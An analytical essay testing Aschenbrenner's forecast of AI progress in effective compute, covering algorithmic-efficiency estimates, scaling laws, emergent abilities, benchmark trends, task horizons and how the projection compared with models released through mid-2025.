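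Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76x at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. They therefore trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one, so the two Transformer lines are nearly parallel. By the formula above, each OOM of compute adds 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33 OOM, to the early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

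The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters, and the Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. The mistake wastes more compute as models grow, because the two recommendations diverge further.

Extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues assign to a notable model in 2023, their estimates give:

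| Change | Gain | OOMs | Share of OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain in OOMs. These figures come from the revised paper. The conference abstract gives an earlier total of 6,930x, and some commentators quote totals above 20,000x, which come from an earlier version and extend the calculation to 2025. Ho and colleagues' 22,000x is 6.5 times the revised total. The table leaves out improvements in data, which could explain part of that gap.

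### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the usual formula, the largest Transformer in these runs took roughly 2e17 FLOP. The calculation extends the lines almost five OOMs beyond that. If the difference between the two exponents varied by 25% in either direction, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the lines fixed to the measurements at 1e16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. Better tuning might also improve the LSTM's line, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs.

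The allocation figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recommendation. At GPT-3's 3.15e23 FLOP, the paper's formula gives an efficiency loss of about 11x, but for a model with about 510 billion parameters. GPT-3 had only 175 billion. Entering its actual size and amount of training text into the same scaling law gives a loss of 3x, the figure Aschenbrenner uses.

Anson Ho, assessing an earlier version in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the extrapolation heroic and noted that scale-dependence may itself vary with scale. He still gives scale-dependence considerable weight as an explanation. At his own guess of 10x a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a million-fold gain, which is hard to believe when the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data also contributed, and that it more easily explains why capabilities rose over the previous year without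 much growth in training compute.

Sanderson and colleagues provide some support from a different set of methods. They call a method compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer was worth 20x to 50x and the mixture-of-experts design 7x to 11x, compared with about 1.7x for each of two methods they class as compute-independent.

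Their own experiments are much weaker evidence. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model (to 0.52x and 0.67x) and roughly broke even in the larger one. That fits the theory, but neither method clearly saved compute at either size. The gain from the three "compute-independent" improvements fell from 3.5x in the smaller model to 1.8x in the larger one. The two sizes are too close together to show whether the gain would keep falling, but forecasters clearly can't treat 3.5x as a constant that holds at GPT-4's scale.

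### Byrnes's account and the replies

Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably raised compute efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is 0.11 OOM a year, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's rate. He treats better data, longer inputs and reasoning as important but separate.

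He checks this against nanochat, a recent program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600th of the original cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6x of the reduction, better use of the hardware for 2.5x, better learning methods for 5x and better data for 8x. With those factors, methods and data together account for 40x over seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. He chose the factors to show that his account is possible and did not measure them.

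One commenter replied that the MIT tests omit many innovations and listed fifteen from recent Chinese models, including a training rule called Muon that the commenter estimated at about 2x. A co-author answered that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, so many of these are outside its scope. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after the comments. Another reply was that experiments this small could easily miss gains that appear only in large models, which would make his estimate too low.

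A further reply defended Ho and colleagues' statistical method on the grounds that their data include models trained with similar compute in different years, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better. The argument is right in principle, but the close correlation between compute and date makes the result imprecise.

Byrnes also warns against counting one improvement twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. If the engineers call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain and an outsider also credits the lab with the extra FLOP, the same improvement is counted as both algorithmic progress and physical compute. If physical compute is defined as FLOP performed, the improvement should be counted only as physical compute.

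### What depends on the starting point

When scaling lines aren't parallel, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, which would register as no progress.

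GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest item in the MIT total contributes nothing to Aschenbrenner's jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The remaining items are 1.33x for the four design changes, 3.7x for allocation and 2x for mixture-of-experts, which multiply to about 10x, or 1 OOM. That matches the bottom of his range of 1 to 2 OOMs, before counting any gains from better data. But the 2024 trend that he extends past GPT-4 includes models from before the Transformer, so some of its speed may come from the switch to Transformers, which developers cannot make again.

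The future rate depends on whether methods adopted since GPT-4 improve faster with compute than GPT-4's own methods. Mixture-of-experts may be one such method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. The gain was 7x at 1e22 FLOP in one study and 20x at 1e20 in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant 2x in the MIT calculation. Reinforcement learning may be another such method, since a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes the technique's recent success partly to base models having become good enough to succeed sometimes.

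### If compute growth slows

Using the earlier MIT figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 were 21,400x (4.3 OOMs) along the actual path of compute and 155x (2.2 OOMs) at a fixed 1e18 FLOP. By this calculation, about half of the measured efficiency trend, in OOMs, came from growth in compute.

The table applies that share to Aschenbrenner's rates, on the assumption that the dependent part of the efficiency trend is proportional to the growth of physical compute. The entries are in OOMs of effective compute per year.

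| Growth in physical compute | Efficiency trend independent | Half dependent | Wholly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM a year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 OOM a year | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

With compute growth halved, five OOMs would take 6.7 years if efficiency growth is independent of compute growth, 8 years if it is half dependent, and 10 years if it is wholly dependent. These cases are hard to tell apart in past data because compute grew throughout. The choice between them matters little while compute keeps growing at the old rate.

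Compute can also affect efficiency by helping researchers find new methods. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a companion article to the Sanderson study, argues that the most valuable methods can look useless or harmful in small tests, so researchers need large-scale compute to spot them. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs worldwide. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100 chips. If so, a lab needs plenty of compute for experiments but does not need constant frontier-scale runs, and efficiency could keep improving for a while after the largest runs stopped growing. Redwood Research guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI progress would slow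 perhaps two or three years after compute growth did.

Scale-dependence could speed up progress as well as slow it down. Forethought also points out that useful methods that don't work at today's scale may work in larger runs, in which case past rates could overstate or understate future progress.

### Converting post-training and tools

Post-training gains are harder to add because they vary so much from task to task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) worked out compute-equivalent gains for techniques that developers apply after pre-training. They looked for a published case in which a model with the technique outperformed a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower limit on the gain.

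| Technique | Large gain | Little or no gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | over 3,900x (3.6 OOMs), following instructions | none on many standard language tests | unchanged |
| Toolformer (training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20x (1.3 OOMs), facts, mathematics and dates | none in translation | unchanged |
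| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26x (1.4 OOMs), a set of language tests | about 2x (0.3 OOM) on two others | over 5x and under 50x |
| Chain of thought (working step by step) | over 67x (1.8 OOMs), joining letters from words | under 9x on several other tests | up to 10x |

Most of the techniques studied gained more than 5x on at least one benchmark. Epoch AI puts the usual range for one technique at 5x to 30x, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs.

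The figures vary so widely because they depend on how much scaling improves the score on each task. If a technique raises a score by ΔP and each OOM of training compute would raise it by k, the gain is ΔP/k OOMs. An improvement of 10 points is worth 1 OOM on a task where scaling adds 10 points per OOM, but 5 OOMs where scaling adds only 2. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900x is therefore large partly because making GPT-3 larger did little to make it follow instructions. In other respects, the trained model did not necessarily resemble one with 3,900 times the compute.

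If scaling does not help at all, k is zero and the gain has no finite value. The same problem occurs when a base model can't do the task. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searches for a chemical procedure, writes the code to control laboratory equipment and carries out the synthesis. They give no compute-equivalent gain for such cases because there is no base model that can do the task to compare against. Yet Aschenbrenner's forecast of an automated researcher depends most on these abilities.

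The combined gain from several techniques is also unclear. In two mathematics tests, training on carefully cleaned technical text gained more than 67x in effective compute, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised the gain to more than 2,000x. On two tests in other technical subjects, the published results show only that the two techniques together gained more than 6x. Some techniques work better in larger models, so a gain measured on GPT-3 may not hold for later models.

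### Converting thinking time

Developers can also improve results by using more compute each time the model answers, which researchers call test-time compute. Jones (2021) found that, for programs that play a board game, about 1.2 OOMs more test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs of test-time compute would replace 4/1.2 = 3.3 OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner guesses that, if a similar relationship holds for language models, 4 OOMs more test-time compute, enough to extend a few minutes of work to months, might equal about 3 OOMs of training compute.

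The examples Davidson and colleagues collected imply quite different exchange rates between inference and training compute. With chain of thought, 1 OOM of inference compute replaced almost 1 OOM of training compute on two sets of mathematics problems and at least 1.8 on the letter task. In another method, one model wrote 100 solutions to a mathematical problem and a second model chose the best. This used 2.3 OOMs more inference compute and replaced at least 1.4 OOMs of training compute. An agent that tested and revised its own code used 1.9 OOMs more inference compute and replaced at least 1 OOM of training compute.

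Thinking for longer helps most when a problem has several steps and the model, or another program, can tell good attempts from bad ones. A board game suits this well because the rules determine who has won. More steps will not supply a fact that the model never learned, though a search engine might. On a long project, a model that keeps repeating a failed action will also waste most of the extra compute. The guess of 3 OOMs therefore assumes that developers have already trained the model to plan and correct its mistakes over months of work.

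A developer pays for training compute once but pays for extra thinking on every task. A 10,000-fold increase in thinking may be affordable for one important research problem but far too expensive for routine use, so a model's effective compute would depend on how much its user was willing to spend.

Whether such gains can be added to Aschenbrenner's five OOMs depends on what the efficiency rate already includes. The 2024 rate of 0.43 OOM a year covers only pre-training, so gains from reasoning and tools can be added to it. But Ho's guess of 1 OOM a year includes post-training, so adding the tenfold saving from the first reasoning models would count much of the same improvement twice.

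## Whether each tenfold increase buys the same gain in capability

Aschenbrenner's second jump will match the first only if a tenfold increase in effective compute adds as much capability after GPT-4 as it did before. That requires extra compute to keep lowering loss, lower loss to keep raising benchmark scores, and higher scores to mean that a model can do more useful work. Researchers have measured how loss changes over a huge range of compute, but they know much less about how a given fall in loss changes a model's abilities.

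### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a simple law to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying C by 10 multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each OOM cuts loss by about 11%. Five OOMs cut it by 44%. Halving the loss takes about six OOMs, or a million times the compute.

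Each tenfold increase in effective compute reduces the loss by the same proportion, so the absolute gain shrinks as the loss falls. From a starting loss of 3, the first tenfold increase removes 0.33 and the fifth removes 0.21. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the returns to scale diminish.

Under this formula, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. That is impossible, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off and estimated that the law would break down at or before about 8.6e23 FLOP, give or take an OOM. GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP is above that range. Their estimate depended partly on advice about model size and data that the Chinchilla study later corrected, but it is still a reason not to apply the 44% to the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

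The Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor. They fitted it to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. When a developer divides compute C between N and D in the best way, the rest of the loss falls in proportion to C^−x, where x = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15 (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*). Each OOM therefore removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.69, so two OOMs roughly halve it and five remove 83%.

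The table applies both laws to a model trained with 4e21 FLOP, Aschenbrenner's figure for GPT-2, and to larger ones. The two laws describe different collections of text, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| OOMs added | Loss, Kaplan's law | Loss, Hoffmann's law | Loss above Hoffmann's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 2.21 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
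| 5 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.02 |

By Hoffmann's law, the first five OOMs lower the loss by 0.43 and the next five by 0.07, about a sixth as much. But each set of five removes 83% of the remaining loss above the floor. Whether the second jump equals the first therefore depends on whether capability follows the absolute fall in loss or the proportional fall towards the floor, and we can't tell which from a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the distance from the floor, and thought that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve what a model can do.

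The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's formula and found that the published values fit them poorly, partly because of rounding. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the difference in compute grows between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in the line relating compute to the lowest achievable loss, so projections from small models differ from projections from larger ones. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that choices about training and curve-fitting can change a study's conclusions significantly.

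These problems cast much more doubt on how far loss will fall next than on whether it will fall. Aschenbrenner combines Kaplan's law with later estimates of compute and efficiency and gets a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. That is good evidence that the next few OOMs will lower loss too, if developers can find enough training text.

### What a small fall in loss is worth

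Critics of scaling can make the curves look very flat by defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 then implies that the compute a model needs grows as the 20th power of its accuracy (1/0.05 = 20). Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times the compute, the same factor of about a million as before, and few processes with returns this poor would attract investment.

Much of this flatness comes from using the reciprocal of the whole loss as the unit, since the whole loss includes a part that no model can remove. If we count only the loss above Hoffmann's floor, the power is about 6.5 instead of 20, and halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million times. Returns still diminish steeply, but much less so.

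The loss is also an average over every token, and some tokens matter far more than others, so a small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in capability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that a model typically assigns to the right next token. In Hoffmann's column, that probability rises from 11% to 17% over the first five OOMs, and to 18% over the next five. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation or the conclusion of an argument, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The model would go from rarely getting these tokens right to usually getting them right, but its average loss would fall by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. The second set of five OOMs lowers the loss by 0.07, about sixteen times as much.

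The same 0.07 could also come from slightly better guesses about names and punctuation. A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, but it doesn't guarantee one.

The Chinchilla study shows that percentage changes in loss are a poor guide to changes in ability. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. By the same formula, an optimally trained model would reach Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute, so a gain of roughly 0.6 OOM in effective compute produced those 7 points.

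### S-shaped scores and abilities that appear suddenly

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so a tenfold increase adds many points in the steep middle of the curve and few at either end.

On some tasks the steep part is so steep that an ability seems to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues reported a number of such cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. They are a problem for anyone who counts OOMs, because if small models show no sign of an ability that larger ones will have, a forecaster can't tell from the small models' scores whether it will take one more OOM or six.

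Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the task. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. The probability of credit is p^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
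| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit improves steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth trends when they replotted results with measures that give partial credit, though they accepted that some genuine jumps could exist.

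Later work suggests that some do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave two multiple-choice exams to models at intermediate stages of training. Besides counting right answers, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct choice and a measure of the error across all its probabilities. Both can change by small amounts, so by Schaeffer's argument they should have improved smoothly. Instead, all three measures began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

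*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether a task showed a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet their threshold for a jump, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% one. The survey adds that performance on some tasks, including one kind of arithmetic and some translation, still changes abruptly whichever metric researchers choose.

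Aschenbrenner cites Schaeffer's paper to support his claim that, with the right metric, there is almost always a consistent trend. Even where that is true, it helps his argument less than it seems to, because a smooth trend in one measure is compatible with very unequal gains in the measure that matters to the user. Someone who needs the full ten-digit answer cares about the right-hand column of the table, where raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 60% adds almost nothing and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 24 points.

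### How often benchmark trends hold

OpenAI's coding result for GPT-4, Aschenbrenner's main example of a steady trend, uses the mean log pass rate. This is the logarithm of the model's success rate on each problem, averaged across problems. On this scale, going from 1% to 10% on a problem counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

A straight line on a log-log graph of the mean log pass rate means that each OOM removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to zero, the value for a model that always succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each OOM halves that distance. Halving a logarithm is the same as taking a square root, so a typical success rate of 1% would rise to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% over five OOMs. The line would be straight, but at one OOM a year the yearly gains would be 9, 22, 25, 19 and 12 percentage points. Such a trend is regular enough to use for prediction without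 showing that each OOM brings the same gain in capability.

A forecaster who tries several transformations and keeps the one that gives a straight line also risks choosing the graph to fit the conclusion. It would be better to choose the transformation in advance and count how many tasks then give a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, did something close to this. They took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) met this test. On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss fell, or improved and then got worse. Scores on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

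Trends on a single task could also change with the details of how they were measured. Two research groups trained models on several of the same collections of text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups' methods differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure loss. Models trained on either of two collections followed the same trend on a test of common sense when loss was measured on web pages, but one collection appeared much better when loss was measured on computer code.

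These results are weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner than the 39% suggests. The models in one of the two groups had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2, and may have been too small to do many of the tasks. One task seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too close together, and five OOMs cover a much wider range. Also, Aschenbrenner's claim is about general capability, and irregularities on single tasks tend to cancel out in an average. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might make the trends more reliable.

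Even so, a forecaster can't assume that any particular ability will follow the trend, and an AI researcher's job requires many abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that someone would have to check whether a lower loss leads to better performance on relevant tasks. They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth even when no one can tell from it which technologies will produce it.

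Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design and training settings, as long as they are trained on the same data. Effective compute is a useful measure only if this is true, because it treats a better design and a larger budget as equivalent when they reach the same loss. But better data seem to account for much of the measured progress in efficiency, and changing the data changes which abilities a given loss brings.

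### Whether the Epoch Capabilities Index answers the question

On the capability scale behind the ECI, model scores rise nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that relationship is an empirical finding, it is good evidence that each tenfold increase in training compute brings an equal gain in capability, at least as measured by the index.

Ho and colleagues fitted the scale using only benchmark scores, not the models' compute or release dates, so they did not build the line in directly. They saw it when they later plotted capability against compute.

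But the shape of the curve brings in part of the answer. They chose an S-shaped curve to convert capability into scores, partly because benchmark scores tend to follow such a curve as compute grows. Write S for the curve, and suppose that scores on a benchmark really do follow

score = S(a × log compute + c)

where a and c are constants. The index assumes that

score = S(α × (capability − D))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Setting the two equal gives

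capability = D + (a × log compute + c) / α

which is a straight line in log compute. For a single benchmark, then, the line only restates the S-shaped curve that researchers had already seen in the scores.

The index also shows that benchmarks of very different difficulty fit on the same line. If the leading models had progressed less per OOM on the harder benchmarks, capability would have flattened on the scale. The absence of obvious flattening is a real finding, but the scale's unit depends on the chosen curve, and the same data could have bent with another curve.

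When the researchers estimate algorithmic progress, they assume the straight line holds, with the same slope for every model. Yet they estimate the slope at 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Taken at face value, an OOM added 40% less capability in the newest family than in the one before it, which would fit diminishing returns. But each slope depends on only four models, so the difference could just as well be noise. The researchers also say they lack the data to test whether returns change with scale, so the index cannot rule out a moderate decline.

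### From single steps to long tasks

Small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. The probability of success is p^n. The longest task with an even chance of success then has

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Length at one minute a step |
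|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 69 | 1.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 | 12 hours |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 116 hours |

A model whose accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9% makes a tenth as many errors and can complete tasks ten times as long. Its score rises by less than one point, though, and most people would say that progress had stopped. The best answer to the complaint that returns to compute are tiny is that the usual benchmarks compress progress near the top of the scale, while task length does not.

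More compute does not necessarily produce the required fall in errors. If errors per step fell at the same rate as the loss above Hoffmann's floor, by about 30% per OOM, task length would grow only 1.4x per OOM, or about sixfold over five OOMs. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew about 135-fold over roughly five OOMs of effective compute, or 2.7x per OOM. In this simple model, that growth requires errors per step to fall by 63% per OOM, much faster than the loss. Post-training probably accounts for some of the difference. Models may also improve faster on the rare tokens on which a task depends than on the average token. Nobody has established how much either contributes, so the argument from the loss formula to task length remains incomplete.

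The formula p^n is also crude because it ignores the ability to notice and correct mistakes. If a model gets 99% of steps right and catches nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps instead of 69, with the same basic accuracy. Training a model to check its work can therefore lengthen the tasks it can complete as much as a large increase in compute would. Errors can also be worse than the formula assumes. A model that keeps repeating a failed action does not have a 99% chance of success on each attempt, and a model that lacks essential knowledge will fail however short the task is.

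Measured horizons give more direct evidence. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises in a straight line with its capability score:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the others. It accounted for 85% of the variation. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. Their slopes for the Llama families imply that an OOM of compute adds 0.28 to 0.46 units, so it should multiply the horizon by 2.8 to 5.5.

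The low end almost equals the 2.7x per OOM from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If these numbers hold, five more OOMs would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 160 to 4,900, at least as much as the first five did. This is the best quantitative support for the premise of equal gains, but it is shaky because it combines slopes from a dozen Llama models with a formula fitted to models from many developers, some of which get much of their horizon from post-training. It also assumes that every doubling of task length is the same gain in capability.

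### From test scores to useful work

Unlike most work, benchmark questions state the problem clearly, include the information needed to solve it, and have an answer that someone can check, all of which favours the model. An employee often has to find out what the problem is first, and may not learn for months whether the solution was right. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

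Gains don't carry over evenly from one benchmark to another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability score predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is probably because the companies concentrated on different abilities. If a developer trains a model with popular tests in mind, the model's scores on those tests will rise faster than its ability to do work unlike them.

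The time-horizon tasks are closer to real work than exam questions, so they offer a partial check. Most single benchmarks predict horizons only moderately well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation, compared with 85% for the combined score. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though it consists of programming problems. So a broad rise across many tests does seem to bring longer practical tasks, but a rise on one test can be very weak evidence of this. METR's tasks also mostly concern software and can be scored by a computer, so they don't test the less orderly parts of a job.

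### Diminishing returns to spending

Even if every OOM brings an equal gain, so that capability rises in a straight line against log compute, each gain costs ten times as much as the last. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and developers could only buy more of the same compute, the next OOM would cost an extra $900 million, the one after it $9 billion, and the third $90 billion. On this view, steady progress on the usual graphs is a sign of rapidly diminishing returns.

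The arithmetic is right, but Aschenbrenner doesn't need good returns per dollar. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, capability rises by the same amount every year. Nor do developers have to pay for the whole increase. On his assumptions, half of the five OOMs come from better algorithms, and cheaper computation supplies almost a quarter of the other half. The cost of a training run would then rise by about 1.9 OOMs, to roughly $8.5 billion, instead of 100,000-fold. (This leaves out the growing cost of the research that produces the better algorithms.)

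Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each level of capability, but unless they also raise the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, the next equal gain still takes ten times as much compute as the last one.

Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on how much more people will pay for each gain in capability. A program that can finish a week's project without help may be worth far more than ten times as much as one that can finish an hour's task, because the buyer no longer has to divide up the project and check every piece. If a model's value grows faster than its cost, developers have a reason to keep spending even though each OOM adds no more capability than the last. If it doesn't, investors will stop paying for further OOMs, which would slow progress even if every scaling law continued to hold.

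## How the projection has fared since GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but its rate of 1 OOM a year implies a figure for every earlier date. July 2025 is a good date for a first check because xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run. GPT-4 was then 2.3 years old, so effective compute should have grown by 2.3 OOMs, half from physical compute and half from better algorithms.

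### The count in July 2025

Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. Nobody has measured the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the 2.3 years between the two models, so they can only be calculated from an estimated yearly rate. A rate of 3x a year gives 1.1 orders of magnitude, and 10x a year gives 2.3.

| OOMs since GPT-4 | Physical compute | Algorithms, 3x to 10x a year | Total |
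|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's rule | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| Largest known run | 1.4 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| Most leading models | at most 0.5 | 1.1 to 2.3 | at most 1.6 to 2.8 |

The lower totals, which assume that algorithms improve 3x a year, are the fairer comparison, because the 10x rate is Anson Ho's guess and includes gains from post-training, which Aschenbrenner leaves out of his count. On these totals, the largest run is slightly ahead of the forecast, while most leading models are at least 0.7 OOM (a factor of five) behind it. If algorithms improved by only 1.57x a year, as in the experiment with old and new training recipes, the totals fall to 1.8 and 0.9 OOM.

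It's also doubtful that any model had 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4. Grok 4 had the physical compute, but Transformer reports that it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements, according to the same report. The leading labs had better methods but used less physical compute.

### An audit after one year

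An independent audit from June 2025 was more favourable. Its author concluded that physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling had each grown by roughly half an OOM a year, as the essay led readers to expect.

For physical compute, the author drew a line that starts at GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP and rises 0.5 OOM a year, then measured each new model's distance from it. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 OOM above the line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below it, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below, and Llama 4 Behemoth was 0.76 below. Some of these distances are too uncertain to mean much. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, which would put the model 0.1 to 0.7 OOM below the line.

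The author also suggested that overheads, such as communication between chips, could multiply Behemoth's total by two to six and bring it close to the line. That correction is fair only if it is also applied to GPT-4, and communication adds time without adding floating-point operations.

The estimate for algorithms has a bigger problem, because it spreads the gains since GPT-4 over 15 months when GPT-4 came out 27 months before the audit. The audit multiplies published savings from three kinds of improvement (1.5x to 2x from better rules for adjusting the parameters, 2x to 3x from mixture-of-experts designs, and 1.2x to 1.8x from better data) to get a total of between 3.5x and 10x. Over 15 months, that is 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year. Over 27 months, it is only 0.24 to 0.44, so the audit's own evidence falls short of Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Even these lower rates may be too high. One reader objected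 that many new rules for adjusting parameters are claimed to bring large savings, but few are ever used in big training runs. GPT-4 may also have used mixture-of-experts already, in which case that saving belongs to the first jump.

For unhobbling, the author estimated 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and called the method heuristic. Part of it treats a ratio of test scores as a ratio of compute. For example, DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, which the audit records as a 4.5x jump. That ratio doesn't measure how much more pre-training would have produced the same score, which could be far more than 4.5x.

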